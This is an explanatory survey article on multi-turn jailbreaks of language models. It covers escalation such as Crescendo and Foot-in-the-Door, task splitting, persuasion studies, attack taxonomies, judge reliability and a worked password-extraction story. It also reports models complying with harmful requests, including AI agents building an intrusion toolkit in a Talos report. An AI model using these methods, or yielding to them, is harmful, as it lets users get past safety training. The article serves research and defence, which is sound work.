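# Multi-turn manipulation of large language models and whether the techniques share one structure

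## What is a multi-turn attack on a language model?

A multi-turn attack on a language model is an attempt by a person to change the model's behaviour over several turns of a conversation, where the effect depends on more than one turn. A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply. The attacker usually aims for a *jailbreak*, an input or series of inputs that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. Whether models manipulate people is a separate question with its own literature.

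Researchers have described many such techniques, including gradual escalation, task splitting, triggers planted in training, corrupted intermediate steps, shifted time frames and constructed personas. Whether these exploit separate weaknesses or one weakness in several forms is an open question. No study appears to have tested all of them together, so any answer has to draw on separate lines of research. The techniques all act on a chat model in the middle of a conversation, which is a simpler thing than it appears to the user.

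### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model continues text. Developers first train it on a huge body of writing, which yields a base model, and then usually train it further on text formatted as conversations. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains that when someone chats with the model, software converts the list of messages into a single sequence of *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write, and inserts markers to show who is speaking. The last marker opens the model's reply. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead.

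A conversation does not change a model's *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input into output. The model can follow the conversation because it reads the *conversation history*, meaning all earlier turns, each time it produces a reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless, which means the developer sends the whole history again with each new message. OpenAI can store a conversation on its own servers, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input. Models learn to use earlier turns mainly in the second stage of training, on example dialogues, as *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

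Two recent works write this down in nearly the same way: Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for multi-turn jailbreaks, and Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 45 attack methods. Let q(t) be the user's message at turn t, r(t) the reply, and H(t−1) the history before that turn. Then

r(t) ~ M( · | H(t−1), q(t) )

H(t) = H(t−1) ∪ { (q(t), r(t)) }

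M is the model, and ~ means "drawn from". The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and the software samples from them, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. H(0) is whatever comes before the first message, usually a *system prompt* with the developer's standing instructions.

In the second line, each reply goes into the history, so the model's own words become part of its next input. A user who cannot write those replies can still influence what they contain. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the marker on these replies designates the model's own output, to trust and continue, while the user's marker designates outside and possibly hostile text. Nothing guarantees that the marker is accurate, and Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant turns need not have come from its model.

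### Refusals, filters and the attacker's reach

Safety training is further training that makes a model decline certain requests. The resulting *refusal* is sampled like any other reply, so training can make it very likely but not certain. Developers also want the system prompt to outrank the user, and the user to outrank a web page the model reads, but training can't guarantee this order either. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) stress in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that the model has to learn the order, because all the text arrives in one stream and the role labels are only conventions.

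Many deployments therefore add a safety filter, a separate program or model that checks messages and can block them. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister et al., 2025) studies a game in which players try to get a password out of a model. In one defence, a second model reads a transcript and decides whether the first has revealed the password, including backwards or in code. A filter's success against multi-turn attacks depends a good deal on how much of the conversation it sees. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that prompts which look benign alone can work as attacks inside a conversation, and *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector scoring one prompt at a time cannot catch an intention spread over several.

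Attackers differ in what they can see and control. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send messages and read replies, and cannot see the weights, the filters or the system prompt. This *black-box* access still lets the attacker choose each message based on the last reply. An attacker may instead control something the model reads during the conversation, such as a web page, an e-mail or a tool result, and need not take part in the conversation at all. Someone with developer access can also insert replies that the model never wrote.

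An attacker with access to the training data can plant a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when a set condition, the *trigger*, is met. Li and colleagues leave such attacks out of their survey, along with single prompts that contain an invented dialogue. That is a reasonable boundary for a survey of jailbreaks, and it helps explain why evidence on backdoors and evidence on escalation rarely appear in the same paper.

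### Guarding a password

Suppose a system prompt gives the password as "heron" and orders the model never to reveal it. If a user asks for the password outright, the request plainly conflicts with the order, and a well-trained model refuses.

Another user takes four turns. The table gives the messages only in outline.

| Turn t | What H(t−1) contains | What q(t) asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system prompt | A short story about a castle guard |
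| 2 | The system prompt, the first request and the story | A new scene: the guard, like the model, keeps a secret word, which the text leaves blank |
| 3 | All of the above and the new scene | A scene in which the guard reminds a forgetful friend of the word, still blank |
| 4 | All of the above and the third scene | The finished story, with the blank filled in |

No single message asks for the password, and the fourth does not mention one. Its meaning depends on the three turns before it, and the model wrote most of the text in those turns. The instruction to keep the password secret is still at the top of the input, unchanged, but the input now also contains a story that would naturally continue with the model supplying a word. If the model writes the password, "heron", the attack has worked, but it may well invent a different word, in which case the attack has failed.

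### Needing the history, or asking until it works

Success at turn 4 does not yet show that turns 1 to 3 did anything. Replies are random draws, and a user who simply asks often enough may get lucky. If a direct request in a fresh conversation succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p that a single attempt succeeds is 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 19% for four independent attempts and about 64% for twenty. Each attempt starts with only the system prompt as history, so this is repetition rather than a multi-turn attack, however many messages the attacker sends.

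The attack in the password story depends on its earlier messages. If the fourth message were sent alone in a new conversation, there would be no story to finish and no blank to fill. A direct request doesn't need that history, so it means the same thing on the twentieth attempt as on the first.

A user who repeats the request within one conversation is an intermediate case. The history grows, though mostly with refusals, and it could make the model more or less likely to comply. Li and colleagues count any attack with at least two queries and their replies as multi-turn, so their definition includes this kind of persistence, even though it did little better than asking once in their own tests. Under the stricter definition, the effect has to depend on more than one turn, and testing that requires comparing the full conversation with the same number of attempts made without it.

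Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, offer a finer version of the test. They take a finished attack, delete the earliest user messages and resend the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the model writes new replies. The attack's *effective horizon* is the smallest number of final messages that gets as far as the original, within a small tolerance. If turns 3 and 4 of the password story were enough to bring out "heron", the horizon would be two turns out of four. On average, roughly half the messages sufficed in the attacks they studied. A short horizon doesn't show how the attacker arrived at those last messages, and the early turns may have been essential for finding them. Chance also affects this test, since the model's replies vary between replays and a shortened version that succeeds once might fail the next time.

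### Judges and success rates

The *judge* is the person, model or program that decides whether an attack has worked. For the password, a program that searches each reply for "heron" is enough. The *attack success rate* is the share of test goals for which the judge decides that the attack worked. If a model is tested on 100 different passwords, one at a time, and the judge finds 30 of them in the replies, the rate is 30%.

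Serpa and colleagues ran a game of this kind with 363 models, giving each a random 16-character code and an order to protect it. An AI agent directed by a researcher then tried to extract the codes and succeeded with 296 of the models. The judge looked for an exact match, which rules out false alarms but misses a code that a model gives away in pieces or in disguise. The figure counts models that gave up the code at least once, under attacks that varied from model to model, so it is not the chance that any one attempt succeeds. It also provides little evidence about multi-turn attacks, since most of the attempts took a single turn.

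Automated judges are much less reliable at identifying harmful advice, which can't be found by searching for a particular string. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task found 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was not harmful. Three general chat models, prompted to act as graders, found between 6% and 65%. Adding one sentence of refusal to the start of a harmful reply, with no other change, reversed 39% to 88% of these graders' correct verdicts. The graders were small open models, and a stronger one might do better.

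*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) checked four specialised judges against 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was hard because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. The paper's more worrying result is that attacks that try many times also accumulate the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as harmful, then by the formula above, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts and gets only harmless replies will still be credited with a success about 63% of the time.

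Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a single rate is hard to interpret without knowing the judge and the number of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken some of the usual comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Papers use the term "success rate" for both a single attempt and the best of fifty, which are different measurements. When Zhang and colleagues held the judge and the number of turns and retries fixed, the ranking of five well-known attacks changed substantially.

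### Internal states, directions and probes

Success rates measure only a model's output, and two attacks can reach the same rate through different computations inside the model. To compare these computations, researchers examine the *internal state*, the numbers a model computes at each layer while it reads and writes text. In the password example, one such state is the list of numbers at a middle layer as the model begins its reply.

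In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit password in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, told it not to reveal the password and asked it for lists of random numbers. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal states. Their best probe identified the first digit with 97.8% accuracy on passwords that were not in its training data, compared with 10% for guessing. Telling a model to keep a secret evidently does not remove the secret from its internal state.

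A *direction* is a line in the space of a model's internal states along which some property varies. A researcher can find one for "has a password" by averaging the states with and without a password in the prompt and subtracting one average from the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues used such differences to alter the model while it ran. At some middle layers, adding the difference to a model without a password made its output much more like the output of a model with one, and removing it from a model with a password had the opposite effect. Averaged over everything they tried, however, the effect was close to zero. Such interventions are stronger evidence than a probe, which shows that information is present but not that the model uses it.

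Probes can also pick up the wrong property. Ye and colleagues wanted a probe that detects which role a model assigns to a piece of text, but in ordinary conversations user messages differ from tool results in style as well as in their role markers. So they wrapped identical passages in five different role markers, leaving only the marker for the probe to learn. Using probes to compare attack techniques raises the same problem. A probe might separate a long, escalating conversation from a short request to play a character by their differences in length, topic or tone.

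## How do researchers classify the techniques?

Researchers who survey jailbreaks sort them by different properties, for example how the attacker organises the conversation, what the messages contain, which weakness in the model the attack exploits or where it enters the system. Whether multi-turn attacks form their own category depends on which property is used. *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts "multi-round" attacks in one class and attacks that use another language model to write the prompts in another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, treats multi-turn interaction as one of four axes that can overlap in a single attack. Overlapping axes seem the better description, because an attacker can easily have a language model write the messages for a long conversation, and that attack would fit both of Xu and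 colleagues' classes.

Three classifications are more detailed. The password story, in which a user has the model write about a castle guard and then asks it to fill in a blank, fits all three, but under quite different headings.

### Sorting by how the attacker organises the conversation

The survey by Li and colleagues covers only multi-turn attacks. It adds the attacker's decisions to the formula for the model's replies. Let T be the attacker's goal, here the word "heron", and let σ(t) be the attacker's strategy at turn t. The attacker may run several conversations at once. K is their number, and S(t) is whatever the attacker carries over from one to another. Each turn then goes as follows:

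σ(t) ~ μ( · | σ(t−1), H(t−1), S(t−1) )

q(t) ~ π( · | T, H(t−1), σ(t), S(t−1) )

r(t) ~ M( · | H(t−1), q(t) )

S(t) = Φ( S(t−1), H(t) )

O(t) = Ω( H(t) )

The attacker chooses or revises a strategy using rule μ and writes a message using rule π. The model M replies. The attacker then updates the shared information using rule Φ and extracts a candidate answer O(t) using rule Ω, which may simply take the last reply. When several conversations are running, H means the history of one conversation in the lines for q and r, and the histories of all of them elsewhere. A judge compares O(t) with T, and the attack succeeds at the first turn where the score reaches a set threshold.

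Li and colleagues derive four dimensions from this loop, one for each place where an attacker can organise how they pursue the goal. They coded 45 published methods to produce the counts in the table.

| Dimension | Part of the loop | Applied to the password | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating the dialogue | The messages q, through π | Lead up to the blank with harmless scenes | 40 |
| Refining the strategy | The strategy σ, through μ | Switch from a story to a crossword after the model invents a word | 32 |
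| Branching over several attempts | The number of conversations K and their histories | Try three stories and continue the one that gets closest | 8 |
| Splitting the goal across sessions | The goal T, with Ω joining the pieces | Ask for one letter in each of five separate conversations | 3 |

The counts add up to far more than 45 because 33 of the methods have more than one label. In the pure form of each dimension, the attacker works on only one part of the loop, but the pure forms are rare. Twenty-three methods combine only escalation and refinement. No method has refinement as its only label, and all eight branching methods also refine their strategy. This overlap is not surprising, because a program that revises its plan still has to write messages, and a program that explores several conversations needs some rule for choosing between them. The four dimensions are therefore much less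 separate in practice than in the formula. The escalation label applies to 40 of the 45 methods, so it hardly distinguishes one attack from another.

Some of the boundaries are also a little odd. Refinement includes attacks that follow a preset schedule the attacker never revises during the conversation. Li and colleagues count splitting a task as escalation if the pieces stay in one conversation and as session-splitting if they go to separate ones. That distinction is useful to a defender because it affects how much of the traffic a safety monitor has to see, but it separates two uses of the same technique for someone studying what the attack does to the model.

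A second reviewer checked the assignments, and the reviewers independently agreed on 40 of the 45 methods (89%). They settled the other five by going back to the original papers. Most disagreements were about whether a method revised its strategy during the attack or only in preparation for it, and whether parallel attempts were coordinated enough to count as branching. The agreement is good, but the figure is not adjusted for chance matches, which would be fairly common because about half the methods share one pair of labels.

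Li and colleagues write that the attacks "share a common structure" despite their surface diversity, because they spread the harmful goal over turns, attempts or sessions instead of putting it in one prompt. They also ran experiments on escalation and refinement that bear on why the attacks work. But the common structure follows largely from how they chose methods for the survey. A method qualified if it used at least two queries with replies, or coordinated several conversations, so every qualifying attack would spread something over an interaction. Their search found 60 records, and they were left with 45 methods after removing four that failed the criteria and 11 that were surveys, benchmarks or frameworks. It is hard to tell from the survey whether attacks chosen on other grounds share the structure, since it excludes attacks that modify the model, including backdoors, and single prompts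 that contain an invented dialogue.

### Sorting by what the messages contain

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), from Sapienza University of Rome, bases its classification partly on a contest in which 48 master's students each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. The nine kinds of task included making the model reveal a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 adversarial dialogues, mostly in Italian, with about three attacking messages each, and 185 of the dialogues succeeded.

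The researchers then labelled every dialogue using a taxonomy based on earlier literature and on what the students did. It has seven families containing 31 techniques, some with further variants. Giarrusso and colleagues call the families mechanism-oriented, but an annotator assigns them from the text of the dialogue, so in effect the families group dialogues by content.

| Family | Typical content | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate |
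|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Gradual escalation, false facts, many examples of compliance | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | A role, a story, a harmless-looking purpose | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Appeals to authority, emotion or urgency | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Distractions, puzzles, a request cut into pieces | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Orders to ignore earlier instructions or avoid refusing | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
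| Privilege escalation | Claims of a special mode or administrator rights | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Misspellings, codes, rarely used languages | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| *No technique* | A direct request | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |
| *Automatic attacks* | Strings that a program had found in advance | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |

The last two rows are categories outside the seven families. Impersonation and fiction is by far the most common family, appearing in 51% of the dialogues, but it is not the most successful.

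Giarrusso and colleagues use "data poisoning" to mean filling the conversation with material that pushes the model towards a harmful answer. The name is unfortunate because most of the security literature uses it for tampering with training data. This family includes gradual escalation, which they call "incremental poisoning". They put cutting a request into pieces in a different family, cognitive overload, whereas Li and colleagues put both techniques under escalation. The password story would get at least two labels, fictional framing and incremental poisoning.

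The success rates are weak evidence about which technique works best. The students chose their own methods, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. On one task, getting the model to break an arbitrary rule, 48% of attempts succeeded. Some dialogues share a beginning because they branch from the same conversation. Most dialogues have several labels, so a single success can count for three or four families. More generally, Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models* that a success rate depends on the whole test set-up, not just the attack.

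The dialogues that used only one technique are a little more informative, because their labels do not overlap. Incremental poisoning alone succeeded in 12 of 36 dialogues (33%), compared with 14% across the whole contest. That fits with escalation being effective by itself, but the sample is small, and the choice of task could still explain the difference.

These labels may also be hard for others to apply. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, 91 successful dialogues without their final replies and asked it to name the techniques that were likely to work. It recovered 22% of the family labels on average, and 26% when its prompt included the taxonomy. This is probably partly because the model was bad at the task and partly because annotators had to choose among several plausible labels.

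### Sorting by the weakness in the model

*From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (Zhou, Sun and Meng, 2026) surveys 43 methods from 36 papers. It sorts them by four weaknesses that explain why the attacks work, rather than by what the attacks look like.

Two of the weaknesses come from training. Safety training covers some kinds of text much better than others, so a request written in a rare language or drawn with text characters may get past it. Zhou and colleagues call this an out-of-distribution attack. Models also pick up human habits from common text, such as staying in a role or deferring to authority, and an attacker can exploit these "implicit patterns". The survey's term "training-derived" refers to these by-products of ordinary training, not to backdoors, which someone has to plant.

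The other two weaknesses arise while the model is running. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, distributes a fixed amount of attention over its input. Extra text can therefore leave less attention for the harmful part, a weakness called "attention dilution". The other, "prefix dependency", arises because the model writes one token at a time, each depending on those before it, so an opening that sounds compliant makes a compliant continuation more likely.

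The survey gives a formula for each weakness. For attention dilution, let x be the original harmful request and T(x) the longer text in which the attacker wraps it. (This T is a way of rewriting a request and has nothing to do with the goal T in the loop.) Then

D = ( length of T(x) / length of x ) × ( attention on distracting tokens / attention on harmful tokens )

Suppose the original request has 10 tokens and the wrapped version has 200, and the model puts 80% of its attention on the distracting text and 10% on the request. The length ratio is 20 and the attention ratio is 8, so D, their product, is 160. An attacker can raise D by making the prompt longer or adding especially distracting material.

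The formula seems hard to apply to the password story, because someone has to mark the harmful tokens and the story doesn't clearly have any. The request to fill in the blank is harmful only because of what the other turns have set up. Marking just the final message could give a quite different value from marking everything that mentions the secret word. The formula seems much better suited to a forbidden request hidden in a long prompt than to a conversation that never states the request.

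Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that current tools cannot measure some of the quantities in their formulas, and that there is no principled way to say how much of an attack's success comes from each weakness. All three authors independently labelled each method by comparing its description with their definitions of the weaknesses, then resolved their differences. They assigned more than one weakness to 31 of the 43 methods. This classification addresses the most relevant question for a theory of shared structure, but its labels are hypotheses about mechanisms that researchers would have to test inside the model.

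This scheme treats the number of turns as a practical feature of an attack, not as a weakness. A second classification covers such features and records whether the attacker sends one query, a sequence of queries or several at once. The survey also records whether the prompt reads naturally, which models the attack depends on and what role any helper model plays. Attacks that search for exploitable human habits tend to use a sequence of queries (the correlation is 0.57, and it remains significant after correction for 99 comparisons). This correlation is weak evidence about conversations, because the sequences include programs that repeatedly test and revise a single prompt. The survey also omits Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door, two well-known attacks that work by gradual escalation.

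Many-shot jailbreaking shows how much the three classifications differ. In this attack, a single prompt contains a long list of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the real question. Li and colleagues exclude such prompts because no conversation takes place. Giarrusso and colleagues group the attack with gradual escalation as a way of corrupting the context. Zhou and colleagues assign it to three of their four weaknesses. The model also reads a history full of compliance in a real multi-turn attack, but there it wrote that history itself. A theory of multi-turn attacks needs to cover whether this difference matters, which cannot be learned from a survey that excludes many-shot jailbreaking by definition.

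### What the classifications leave out

None of the three includes backdoors, because they all cover attacks through the input to a model whose weights don't change. An older survey, Yi, Liu and colleagues' *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), comes closer. It sorts attacks by the attacker's access and includes fine-tuning, meaning further training of the target model on harmful examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights but, unlike a backdoor, need not involve a trigger.

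None of the three has a category for time either. In *temporal framing*, an attacker asks about something as if it had happened long ago or persuades the model that today's date is different. Giarrusso and colleagues' annotators could file this under fiction or rewording, and Zhou and colleagues might call it out-of-distribution if safety training contained few requests in that form.

Existing classifications cover corrupted intermediate steps somewhat better. An *intermediate step* is anything a model produces or reads on the way to its final answer, such as an earlier reply, a piece of reasoning or a tool result. Li and colleagues record the use of tools and memory as side attributes of an attack, not as a separate dimension. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives them more prominence. It covers 116 attacks, including attacks on agents, which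 are systems that plan and act with the help of a language model. The survey sorts attacks made without access to the model's internals by point of contact: the user's messages, planning and reasoning, tools, memory, or messages from other agents.

Mia and colleagues classify an attack's entry point separately from the attacker's objective. A corrupted web page can be used to extract a password or to trigger an unauthorised purchase, and an attacker who wants the password can also talk to the model directly. This separation is worth copying, but their scheme puts some familiar attacks in unexpected categories. They classify Jigsaw Puzzles, which cuts a question into pieces and has the model reassemble it, as an attack on planning and reasoning, even though the pieces arrive in ordinary user messages. Li and colleagues classify it as a form of escalation.

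### Five groups compared

The techniques fall roughly into five groups. The *persona* in the last row is the character a model plays, including its default role of helpful assistant.

| Group | Who acts | When | Do the weights change? | What the attacker corrupts | Are several turns required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation and splitting | The user, or a program in the user's place | During one or more conversations | No | The history, or the link between the parts of a request | Yes, though splitting may use separate conversations |
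| Triggers | Someone with access to training; later, anyone who meets the condition | During training, with the effect in later use | Yes | The model itself | No, but a trigger can extend over several turns |
| Corrupted steps | The user, a developer, or an outsider who controls something the model reads | Between the request and the final answer | No | A reply, a piece of reasoning, a tool result or a stored memory | No; an agent may read many results within one turn |
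| Time frames | The user, or whoever supplies the date | Usually during the conversation | No | The time to which the request or the present seems to belong | No |
| Personas | The user, or a developer through the system prompt | Before or during the conversation | Not usually, though further training can also change a persona | The character the model acts as | No, but a user can build a persona gradually |

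These groups are based on different criteria. Triggers and corrupted steps are defined by where the attacker gets in, through the training process or through something the model reads or writes along the way. Time frames and personas are kinds of content, and could reach the model by almost any route. Escalation is a way of ordering messages, whatever they are about.

One attack can therefore belong to several groups at once. Suppose the user sets the castle story in 1400 and asks the model to speak as the guard, which gives the conversation a time frame and a persona. The conversation escalates over four turns, and by the last turn the model is relying on its own earlier scenes, which are intermediate steps the user steered. If someone had also trained the model to reveal passwords whenever a conversation mentions a castle, the conversation would also contain a trigger. A researcher could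 then correctly file it under any of the five headings.

This makes comparisons between the groups hard to interpret. If a defence stops both "persona attacks" and "escalation attacks", the two might share a weakness, or most of the escalating conversations in the test might also have used a persona. Such overlap would be hard to avoid in the Rome contest, where over half the dialogues involved a role or a story. A better test would vary the two properties separately, by introducing the same persona in one message or over several turns, and by comparing conversations of the same length with and without the persona.

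## How do gradual escalation and task splitting work?

In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with a request the model will accept and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps, each building on what the model has just written. In task splitting, the attacker divides the goal into parts that look harmless and puts the answers together afterwards. Unlike escalation, task splitting can succeed even if the model sees none of its earlier replies.

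### Escalating within one conversation

The best-known escalating attack is Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The user opens with a general question on a related subject, then repeatedly asks the model to expand or rework parts of its last reply, and so rarely has to mention the target. The password story, with its blank to fill in, follows this pattern. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that the attack works because models tend to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text they wrote.

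The researchers examined this with a mild example, getting LLaMA-2 70B, an open model from Meta, to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The full attack used three messages, which asked for a short history of English swearing, then a history of the word, and then a paragraph using the word, referred to only as "it". The researchers then left out messages and estimated the chance of compliance from the first word of the reply, because this model's refusals usually began with "I" and its compliant replies with "Sure".

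| Messages sent | Estimated chance of compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of swearing, history of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| History of swearing, history of the word, paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| History of swearing, history of the word, paragraph request that names the word | Under 1% |

The first message is the least objectionable of the three, yet leaving it out cut the chance of success at the end from 99.9% to 17.3%. More surprisingly, the last two rows differ only in whether the user writes "it" or names the forbidden word. The attack seems to have depended on that word appearing in the model's own replies but not in the final message. However, this is one example on one old model, and the first word of a reply is only a rough guide to the rest.

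Russinovich and colleagues also gave the model its own previous reply one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance generally rose with each sentence, except when a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. The chance of compliance still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence, so no single phrase was responsible. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) looks for the effect of such conversations in the model's internal states.

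Crescendo also works without a human attacker. In the automated version, GPT-4 wrote the messages, over at most ten turns, and withdrew any message that the target refused. It was run ten times on each of 50 harmful requests. Against GPT-4, 56.2% of runs succeeded, and 98% of the requests succeeded at least once. Against Google's Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 100%. The next best method against GPT-4, which repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, succeeded in 40.0% of runs. GPT-4 also judged the results, and people checked only the highest-scoring ones.

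*Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on a finding in psychology that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In a classic experiment, people who had displayed a small road-safety sign were much more willing to put up a large, ugly one. In the attack, a second model writes a series of requests, each slightly more harmful than the last, and the target's compliant replies stay in the conversation history. Across seven models, the average success rate was 94% on one standard set of harmful requests and 91% on another. Each of these requests took about 16 queries on average.

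The comparison also includes single-turn attacks, the best of which averaged 75% and 61%. The other two multi-turn methods did worse, and the stronger of them reached 59% and 55%, so spreading an attack over several turns is evidently not an advantage in itself.

Crescendo's messages stay innocuous to the end, while those of Weng and colleagues become openly harmful. For the password, their method might work like a guessing game, in which the user asks whether the password is a word, then whether it names an animal, then whether the animal is a bird, and finally which bird. The earlier answers give away most of the secret, so the last one adds little. If a model's refusals depended only on how much each reply adds, it could reveal "heron" without becoming any more likely to reveal a password outright.

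### Splitting a goal into harmless parts

Suppose a school tells its tutoring model not to translate pupils' homework for them. A pupil pastes in the whole text, and the model refuses. She then asks about one sentence at a time, which is an ordinary question for a tutor, and assembles the translation herself. The model could in principle notice that the sentences form a single text if she asks about them all in one conversation, but if she opens a new conversation for each sentence, each one contains only a single sentence of the homework.

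In the second case, where the task is split across sessions, the model has no earlier replies to build on, and each answer may be exactly what the school wanted from a tutor. The influence of the model's own words therefore can't explain why splitting works, even if it explains escalation. Splitting works because no single conversation contains enough information to recognise the goal.

Task splitting also requires parts that have innocent uses. Harmful software suits it much better than a secret password does, because most components of a harmful program also appear in harmless ones. A request for the password's third letter conflicts with the instruction to keep it secret almost as plainly as a request for the whole password.

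Some evidence of task splitting comes from real attackers. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, draws on prompt logs that AI tools had left on computers. Talos found that attackers got past safety training by spreading risky work over several sessions and files. The most elaborate case was Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into computer networks. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, none of which had the whole objective, and wrote 15 playbooks for separate stages. Talos connects the toolkit with successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia, and found little or no sign that the models objected.

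It is hard to say how much of this was due to splitting. The operators also reportedly described the tasks in neutral language, and security professionals use similar tools legitimately, so a model might have accepted some of the work even if it had seen the full plan.

### Does the comparison with human persuasion explain anything?

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), by a group based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, is the most direct test of the psychological comparison. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted drug. They tested seven principles of persuasion, such as authority and scarcity, from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. Overall, the principles raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

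The commitment condition is the one that resembles escalation. In the insult version, the user first asked the model to call them a bozo and then asked it to call them a jerk. Compliance with the second request was 100%, compared with 19% when the user made that request alone. (The researchers' summary gives the baseline as 10% in another place.)

The main study in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models with reasoning switched on: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The forbidden requests asked how to make six regulated substances, chosen because the models neither always refused nor always explained them in a pilot. The researchers ran each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. An automated judge graded the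 replies as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. Across the seven principles, average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%.

These are large effects, but the commitment result is harder to interpret than the others. For most of the principles, the control prompt closely resembles the persuasive one. The authority control, for example, has a stranger ask the question instead of Marie Curie. The commitment control contains only the request, whereas the persuasive version adds an earlier turn in which the model answers an easier question about a related substance. The added turn makes the history longer, introduces the topic and gives an example of the kind of answer the user wants. Any of these could raise compliance, even if nothing like commitment is involved.

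The effect in humans is also smaller than the classic experiment suggests. Meta-analyses put the average correlation between receiving the small request first and agreeing to the larger one at about 0.15 to 0.17, which accounts for 2% to 3% of the variation in compliance. In one of them, nearly half of the individual studies found no effect or the opposite one. The Wharton results can go on the same scale. If compliance is p₀ in the control group and p₁ in an equally large treatment group, and p̄ is the average of the two, the correlation is

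φ = (p₁ − p₀) / ( 2 √( p̄ (1 − p̄) ) )

The correlation φ is about 0.38 for the rise from 47% to 83%, more than twice the human average, and about 0.8 for the bozo experiment. If models had simply picked up a human habit, it would be odd for it to be so much stronger in models than in people. The comparison is rough, because 500 conversations with the same model and prompt vary much less than 500 people do, and this alone could inflate the correlation.

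Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models. They find it most plausible that human text often shows people deferring to experts and keeping commitments, and that training on human feedback then rewards socially cooperative answers. Some of their observations fit this explanation well. In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), Meincke and Shapiro report that a model becomes more likely to do something if told that a survey of people favoured it, while a survey of AIs has no effect. They also say that compliance falls sharply when newer models detect a persuasion tactic. A general tendency to go along with whatever the prompt suggests would not obviously produce either result.

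Neither observation is about commitment, however, and escalation has a simpler explanation. A history in which the assistant keeps answering is a pattern, and the most natural continuation is another answer. This explanation would apply equally to a model that had picked up no human habits of consistency, provided it continued patterns in its input. The swear-word experiment fits neither explanation well, because the same two acts of compliance preceded a success rate of 99.9% in one version and under 1% in the other.

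The opposite tactic, known as door-in-the-face, could help separate the two explanations. The user makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for something smaller. In a replication of the original study on people, 51% agreed to the smaller request, compared with 34% of those who heard only that request, although people often agree without following through. If models have learned human patterns of compliance, the tactic should help. If they mainly continue the conversation so far, a refusal in the history should make another refusal more likely. The seven Wharton conditions do not include this tactic. The automated version of Crescendo and Weng and colleagues' method both remove refused messages from the history. Their designers may have expected refusals to make later requests less likely to succeed, but removing the messages is not a good test of that.

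"Foot-in-the-door" is therefore an accurate name for the order of the requests. The evidence that it also identifies the cause is weak.

### Why are some models much harder to escalate against?

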